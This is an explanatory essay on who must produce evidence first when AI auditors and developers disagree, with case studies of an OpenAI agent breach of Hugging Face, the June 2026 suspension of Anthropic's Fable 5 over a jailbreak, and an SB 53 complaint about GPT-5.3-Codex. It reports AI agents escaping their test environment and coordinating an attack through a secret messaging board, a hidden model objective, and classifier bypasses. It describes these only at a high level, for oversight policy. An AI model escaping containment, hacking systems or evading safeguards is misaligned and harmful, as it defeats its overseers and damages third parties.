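# Who must produce evidence first in disputes between AI auditors and developers

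## Burdens of proof and the kinds of access an auditor can have

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer's claims about it, by someone outside the company. Auditors look for dangerous abilities, discrimination or deception, and gaps between a company's safety policy and its practice. The developer holds most of the evidence they need, including records of what the system did and the model itself. When a developer declines an auditor's request for evidence, either the auditor must first give reasons for suspicion or the developer must first give reasons for confidence. Courts have been deciding which side goes first for centuries, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

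In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An outsider who suspected that the model was unsafe, or that OpenAI had been careless, needed records that only OpenAI had. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The public depends on OpenAI's own account for the time before and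 after that week. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

Who must produce evidence first depends on two separate questions. The first is how well an auditor must support a suspicion with evidence before the developer must grant deeper access, meaning anything beyond putting questions to the model and reading its answers. The second is when a developer must show that a model is acceptably safe even if nobody has raised a doubt. The answers can differ, since a law could require every developer to file safety evidence before release without giving auditors any way to see records afterwards.

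### The burdens in a lawsuit over a sunken barge

An ordinary suit over lost goods illustrates the legal terms. On 23 October 1937, a tank barge sank in smooth water in New York harbour while loading molasses, though nothing had struck it. The cargo owner claimed that the barge was unseaworthy, which would have broken a promise in the contract. The barge's operator blamed its own mate, who had stopped to chat with men on the next vessel while the rear tanks kept filling. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the dispute in *Commercial Molasses Corp. v. New York Tank Barge Corp.* (1941). The cargo owner was in roughly the same position as an AI auditor, because the barge and its crew belonged to the other side.

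"Burden of proof" covers two different duties, as the New York Courts explain in *What is burden of proof?*. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. A party that fails to do so loses without further inquiry, either by dismissal or by a directed verdict, in which the judge decides the matter instead of the jury (FindLaw, *Burden Of Production*). The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof, which is separate from both burdens, is how convincing the evidence must be. The cargo owner had to show that unseaworthiness was more likely than not, the usual standard in civil suits, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

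The cargo owner began with both burdens. To meet the burden of production, it had to make an initial showing (a prima facie case), which is the evidence a challenger must offer before the other side has to answer. It had very little evidence, but it was enough that the barge was sound and sank in calm water with nothing touching it, which does not usually happen. The operator then had to respond, because the Court reasoned that someone who keeps another person's goods is generally better placed than the owner to know how they were harmed, and so must come forward with what they know. If the operator had stayed silent, the judge could have drawn an adverse inference, treating the failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt the operator.

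A presumption is a firmer version of the same device, a conclusion that holds until someone produces evidence against it. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption in a US civil case moves the burden of production to the other party and leaves the burden of persuasion where it was, unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. The Supreme Court gave little weight to which label applied to the barge. Either way, the operator only had to produce enough evidence to make seaworthiness as probable as unseaworthiness, and did not have to prove that the barge was sound.

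The operator produced that evidence. The cargo side's own representative had found the tanks dry and clean before loading, and neither a diver's examination of the wreck nor later examinations in dry dock found persuasive evidence of a defect. The evidence of overfilling was no better, and the trial judge found that the cause remained in doubt, so the cargo owner lost. For part of the suit, the operator had to produce evidence while the cargo owner still had the burden of persuasion. Lawyers call a rule with this effect burden shifting, a term that also covers rules that move the burden of persuasion itself to the other side. In criminal law, vLex's *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary from an evidence textbook, explains that in some jurisdictions the accused must produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

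The same evidence would have produced the opposite result if the operator had been a common carrier, a business with a special legal duty to deliver goods safely. A common carrier has to prove that the loss falls within a recognised excuse, and doubt counts against it. Justice Black, dissenting, saw no good reason for the difference. Courts had justified the carrier's heavier burden on the ground that the carrier is usually the only one who knows the facts, and a customer of a private barge knows just as little. Black thought that superior knowledge justified the burden of persuasion as well as the duty to come forward with evidence, while the majority thought it justified only the latter.

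Almost the same disagreement arises when the barge operator is replaced by an AI developer. An outsider might find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and use it to extract instructions for an attack on a computer network. That could serve as an initial showing, and the developer would have to produce records of whether anyone else had done the same. The two cases differ in two ways. First, the barge operator had no trade secrets to protect, whereas a developer may refuse access for reasons unrelated to guilt, which weakens any adverse inference from the refusal. Second, even a common carrier has to explain itself only after a loss. A rule of affirmative safety would put the burden on the developer earlier, requiring it to present evidence that risk is acceptably low before it may proceed.

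### What each step of access reveals and what it costs

The most limited form of access lets an auditor put questions to the model and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares it to crash-testing a car, because the auditor chooses the inputs, including situations that have not yet arisen, and gets evidence about the system itself. But auditors find only what their questions bring out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they can support. An audit at the lowest grade typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. It can catch dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but it misses those that take sophisticated prompting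 to bring out and anything the company meant to hide. Black-box access also creates risks for the developer. Goyal and colleagues point out that someone with ordinary query access can infer characteristics of a model, extract training data from it, train an imitation or work out jailbreaks.

An auditor can also be given output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each candidate word before choosing one, so these numbers show how close the alternatives came. Their usefulness depends on what the auditor suspects. In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a simulated developer sometimes cheated by reporting a small model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor who saw only the answers did no better than chance at catching this, however many queries it made. Adding the model's raw score, from which a probability can be calculated, improved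 detection by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, deeper access made little difference and extra queries helped far more. Probabilities also give more information to anyone trying to copy the model, because they show how it ranked the answers it did not give.

Logs are stored records of what people asked a model, what it answered and what it did. An auditor cannot find out what a model did last month by questioning it today. Fortune reported that the METR and Redwood analysis concentrated on how OpenAI's agents had used a secret messaging board to carry out the attack together. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that without records of the agents' activity. Much of the risk of opening logs falls on users, whose conversations can contain private matters and who have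 no part in the dispute. Logs are also weaker evidence than they seem if the developer chooses which ones to hand over. Brundage and colleagues want tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure for their highest grade of audit, but they do not consider it feasible yet.

Internal documents and training records can show what a developer knew and intended. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, whose news feed around 2017 weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A whistleblower made this public in 2021. An auditor with the training records could have asked about the weighting years earlier, but could not have determined from those records alone how the finished system behaved, because the same data and procedure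 can yield many different models. Documents and staff interviews also let an auditor compare a company's written policy with its practice, or notice that it published only its favourable test results.

Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model, so trade secret concerns are strongest when an auditor seeks access to it. Secrecy is also hardest to separate from safety here. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). This overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

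The last step is access to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An auditor who has them can inspect the model's internal activity, retrain it, or remove its safeguards to test the worst it could do. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that giving even a company's own internal auditors wider access to such assets could lead to catastrophic misuse or threaten national security.

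An auditor may not need a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot take the weights away. Even more limited access can provide some of the benefit. In tests of lie detection on four language models, Goyal and colleagues found that nearly all the gain from internal access came from a single layer of activity, the one closest to the output. A detector trained on 100 transcripts with that layer slightly outperformed one trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. Internal access does not guarantee reliable detection, however, because the detectors' average scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not met in training. The protective technology is also new. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that had so far covered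 only small systems outside live use.

One kind of access does not always include the others. Someone with the weights can regenerate the model's answers and probabilities, but the weights contain no record of who used the model or why a manager approved its release. A request for "more access" is therefore incomplete until the auditor says what they suspect.

### Who can demand anything

A hired auditor, paid or invited, has the rights that the contract grants. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as custom-made, with terms that outsiders rarely see, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Control over publication was still in dispute in October 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had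 agreed within days. Yet two people told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also choose who carries out the reviews. An auditor who dislikes the terms can refuse the job or, if the contract allows, say publicly what they could not examine.

A regulator's rights come from statute, so they do not depend on the developer's consent. Many US agencies can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. But a statute applies only to what its wording covers. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues observe that the breach did not count as one because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

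Outsiders such as academics, journalists and campaign groups have no right to demand anything from the developer. They can question the public product as any customer can, publish what they find, or take it to a regulator. They therefore usually have to make an initial showing from the model's answers alone. Freedom-of-information law helps only with records the government holds, and it doesn't always secure those. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the US government's voluntary AI testing framework and reached an agreement in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

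One organisation can hold more than one of these positions. METR was an invited auditor for one week of July and an outsider to everything else that happened at OpenAI. It now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer can refuse that request unless a contract or statute requires it to comply.

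## The United States suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Unlike an academic or a hired auditor, the government could act first as the challenger, and the argument was about how much evidence it needed and who was entitled to see that evidence.

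### The Amazon report and the order

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic equipped it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

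Anthropic produced the first evidence in the dispute. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of cyber abilities. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model as showing that the UK institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. US officials also knew the release date and did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

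By 11 June, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had written a report on a way to bypass its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the finding. That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

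Amazon shared its report with officials, according to Axios, and at least five other companies called the administration between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that, according to officials, all six had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Neither outlet named the five or described their evidence. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

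The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further detail. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

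The same day, Anthropic protested that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had, however, reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. Its complaint was therefore the narrower one that the government had not put its own case in writing, so Anthropic had to guess which findings it was answering. Outsiders knew even less, because the government had published neither the order nor its reason nor its legal basis, as the law and policy journal Just Security noted. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

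### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber abilities beneath it. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Commerce "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the flaw or pause access. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive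 order on AI security that President Trump signed on 2 June.

Sacks also used Anthropic's own warnings against it. The company had repeatedly described its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the general public, and Sacks wrote that it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. This is the best part of the government's case, because Anthropic had already conceded that the model was dangerous without safeguards. The government needed evidence only that the safeguards could fail, and Amazon had supplied some, but Sacks's argument doesn't show how far they had failed.

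A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that on the first call it received no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two accounts may be compatible. Anthropic eventually dealt with the flaw by training a new classifier, which takes longer than 90 minutes, so an instruction to fix or withdraw the model by mid-afternoon was in practice an instruction to withdraw it.

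Some of the government's suspicion came from sources other than Amazon. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, though Nolan noted that it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

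Anthropic might have been able to test this last suspicion by searching its logs to see whether anyone else had used the technique. It had required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been public for only three days. In its account of the settlement, Anthropic describes reviewing Amazon's report "and evidence" with the government but does not mention such a search.

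Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's two legal grounds. The first is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that ground to impose a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce had also long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

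Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce might argue that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities by querying it at scale. The essay finds little support for this argument in the existing rules. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

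In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments, and that a letter of this kind doesn't need other departments' formal sign-off. A government evaluation would be much better evidence than a call from an investor in the company, but it would be hard for outsiders to check. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that, days after the executive order of 2 June, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

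Commerce both raised the challenge and decided it, whereas in the suit over the sunken barge a court with no stake in the matter weighed both sides. Commerce judged for itself whether the risk was unacceptable, so from the first phone call Anthropic had to persuade its accuser without having read the accusation. On 18 June, four House members from both parties raised this problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick what evidentiary thresholds the department had applied, which technical evaluations it had relied on and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to remedy it.

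### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new. On 12 June it said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it published a fuller comparison, in which less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried eight other models on that task, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded.

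Security experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report. By her own account, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic had given it to her and brought her in to assess it, so she was not a neutral reader. The administration replied by calling her a "radical Democrat" and did not address her assessment. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

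Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the results in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a bypass that the researchers tried on easy material might also have worked on hard material. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe the test needed to establish that, which is to try the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot find. The government could also have run this test, using Amazon's report and a working copy of Fable 5.

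Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent and "grounded in technical facts". It also argued that one narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. That would harm a system that depends on volunteered evidence. After Amazon came forward with a finding, Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion, lost its main product overnight, so the next company to find a jailbreak has a reason to tell only the developer.

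### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday 16 June. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Sacks publicly described a milder demand, which was only for a patch to one known flaw. The difference matters because a company can patch a known flaw and test the patch, but no amount of testing could show that a safeguard is impossible to bypass.

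The demand covers every prompt that anyone could ever write. Even if Anthropic had tried a million hostile prompts and blocked every one, it would not have proved that it met the demand, because a single failure on another prompt would show that it hadn't. Enough tests can support the claim that failures are rare among prompts like the ones tested, but attackers look for prompts unlike those.

Good test results can go out of date quickly. In January 2026, as CNAS recounts, one of Anthropic's defences withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack in February, so the January tests could not have measured resistance to it. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

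Better engineering makes jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, but it doesn't eliminate them. Safeguards learn from examples which requests to permit and which to forbid, and CNAS points out that no model generalises perfectly from its examples. Any model that answers questions at all may therefore answer a dangerous one. In cybersecurity, the line between permitted and forbidden requests is already blurred, because an attacker and a defender can make the same request for opposite reasons. Moussouris thought that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

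A demand for unbreakable safeguards therefore sets the standard of proof at certainty, and a developer who bears the burden of proof under that standard always loses. Officials could defend this outcome by arguing that if a model is too dangerous without safeguards and no safeguards are certain, perhaps nobody should offer it to the public. That argument rests on the model's abilities, so it would have been just as strong before Amazon found anything, and it would apply to every developer whose model reached the same level. An administration official did tell Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, and that no other model on the market had yet reached that level.

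### What ended the dispute

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion to the wrong users and found appropriate safeguards in place. It dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was relying on who the users were. It was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

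Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic then described the evidence. It had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not say how many attempts this figure was based on. A 99% block rate is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time. Anthropic says that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for misuse. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

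CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words. This is the closest thing in the dispute to an independent tester's finding, though the public learned of it through Anthropic, the company under test. It also weakens the government's original case. If CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards too, its tests support Anthropic's position of 12 June at least as well as they support the decision to lift the order. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and one rival model had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which broke two other models for under $300 each.

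In the rest of the settlement, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to DW's summary of Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that Commerce had updated its evaluation of the diversion risk. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

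So the government accepted a good patch for one technique, far short of safeguards that nobody can bypass. It also gained access to future models before anyone has found a flaw in them, which Amazon's report had not put at issue. This access is formally voluntary. The executive order of 2 June invites developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they decline. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

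### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. After the settlement, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
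| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for example because no fix is available soon, but they may not lower it.

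Capability gain depends on what attackers could already do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe, because the example assumes no other tool could find it. The same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could have used the scale to test much of what was disputed in June. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the results in Amazon's report belong at CJS-0. If the officials were right that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full abilities, it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth.

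The draft ties severity to how quickly the developer should respond, but a government could attach its own powers to the levels. CNAS proposes a similar scheme with slightly different criteria. Government specialists would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and judge how serious it was. The least serious jailbreaks would call for a patch, more serious ones for identity checks on users and wider corrections to the safeguards, and the most serious for cutting off public access. Under such a rule, a CJS-0 finding could justify asking for a patch, but a shutdown would require a reproduced finding near the top of the scale.

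However, a severity score is not a standard of proof. A rumoured critical jailbreak would score high if it were real, which is why the CNAS proposal to reproduce the attack first is so important. Allowing scores to be raised but never lowered could also bring back the problem of June, unless whoever raises a score has to give reasons. The baseline also moves, so if a rival's model with easily broken safeguards counts as an existing tool, one careless developer lowers the scores of everyone else's jailbreaks even as the total danger grows.

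Outsiders need a way to submit findings before anyone can score them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may also report it to other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical risks. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes altogether.

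In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Security teams grade software flaws in much the same way. A voluntary industry standard would give the Commerce Department a common measure, but the department would not have to use it before sending another letter.

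## The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex under California's disclosure law

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could rely only on OpenAI's published documents and a new California law that penalises large developers for departing from their published rules. Unlike the Commerce Department in June, it had no power to issue orders.

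### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The central provision requires these developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and manages the dangers of using models internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

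The provision sets no safety thresholds of its own. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The law then requires a company to follow the rules it has chosen.

With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card, which companies usually release with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted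 version for five years.

Other information goes only to the state. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also report incidents to the office, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The attorney general enforces the law, and Forlini gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

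SB 53 gives outsiders no right to the test data behind a summary, the redacted passages, the logs or the model. The developer must publish a way for people to contact it, but the provision doesn't oblige it to answer. Employees can still bring evidence from inside the company to outsiders, and SB 53 extends their whistleblower protections. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature also dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general write detailed regulations. The attorney general therefore cannot use rulemaking to specify how precise a framework must be.

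### The allegation and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI sorts models by risk under its Preparedness Framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity, which means OpenAI thought it could facilitate significant cyber harm. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards at that rating. These are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

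OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with the model. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

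Anyone could check much of this dispute because the cyber rating and the framework were public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The safety report could show only whether OpenAI had described the safeguards, not whether it had used them, but this mattered less because OpenAI argued that the safeguards weren't required.

SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI therefore had to publish a revised framework if "in conjunction with" was a new condition, but not if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. The published wording is some evidence of which reading is correct, but the best evidence would be OpenAI's drafts and discussions from when it wrote the rule.

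The Midas Project had the least evidence about autonomy. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair reason for suspicion, since the newer model was markedly better at coding. But topping a benchmark shows that a model beat its rivals, whereas OpenAI's safeguards depended on whether the model passed OpenAI's own threshold. To check that, an outsider would need the full proxy test results, the pass marks and a record of what the Safety Advisory Group considered.

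Even those records might not have settled the question, because OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked it. Whether this hurts OpenAI depends on who has the burden of persuasion, which depends partly on the framework's wording. If the test evidence is evenly balanced, OpenAI may release a high-rated model without safeguards under a rule that requires them *once the model is shown to be autonomous*, but not under a rule that requires them *unless it is shown not to be autonomous*. A developer that writes its own framework can therefore decide who loses when the evidence is uncertain, or leave the wording ambiguous and put off that decision until someone complains.

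The good-faith exception covers misleading statements, so an honest belief in the narrower reading could be a defence to a charge that OpenAI misdescribed its compliance. But the provision has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it.

The Midas Project had enough for an initial showing. It had OpenAI's own rating, a plausible reading of OpenAI's rule and an apparent omission, which is at least as much as the owner of the lost molasses had. In a lawsuit, the next step would have been for OpenAI to produce its autonomy results. Because no judge was involved, OpenAI could answer with a statement to a reporter instead.

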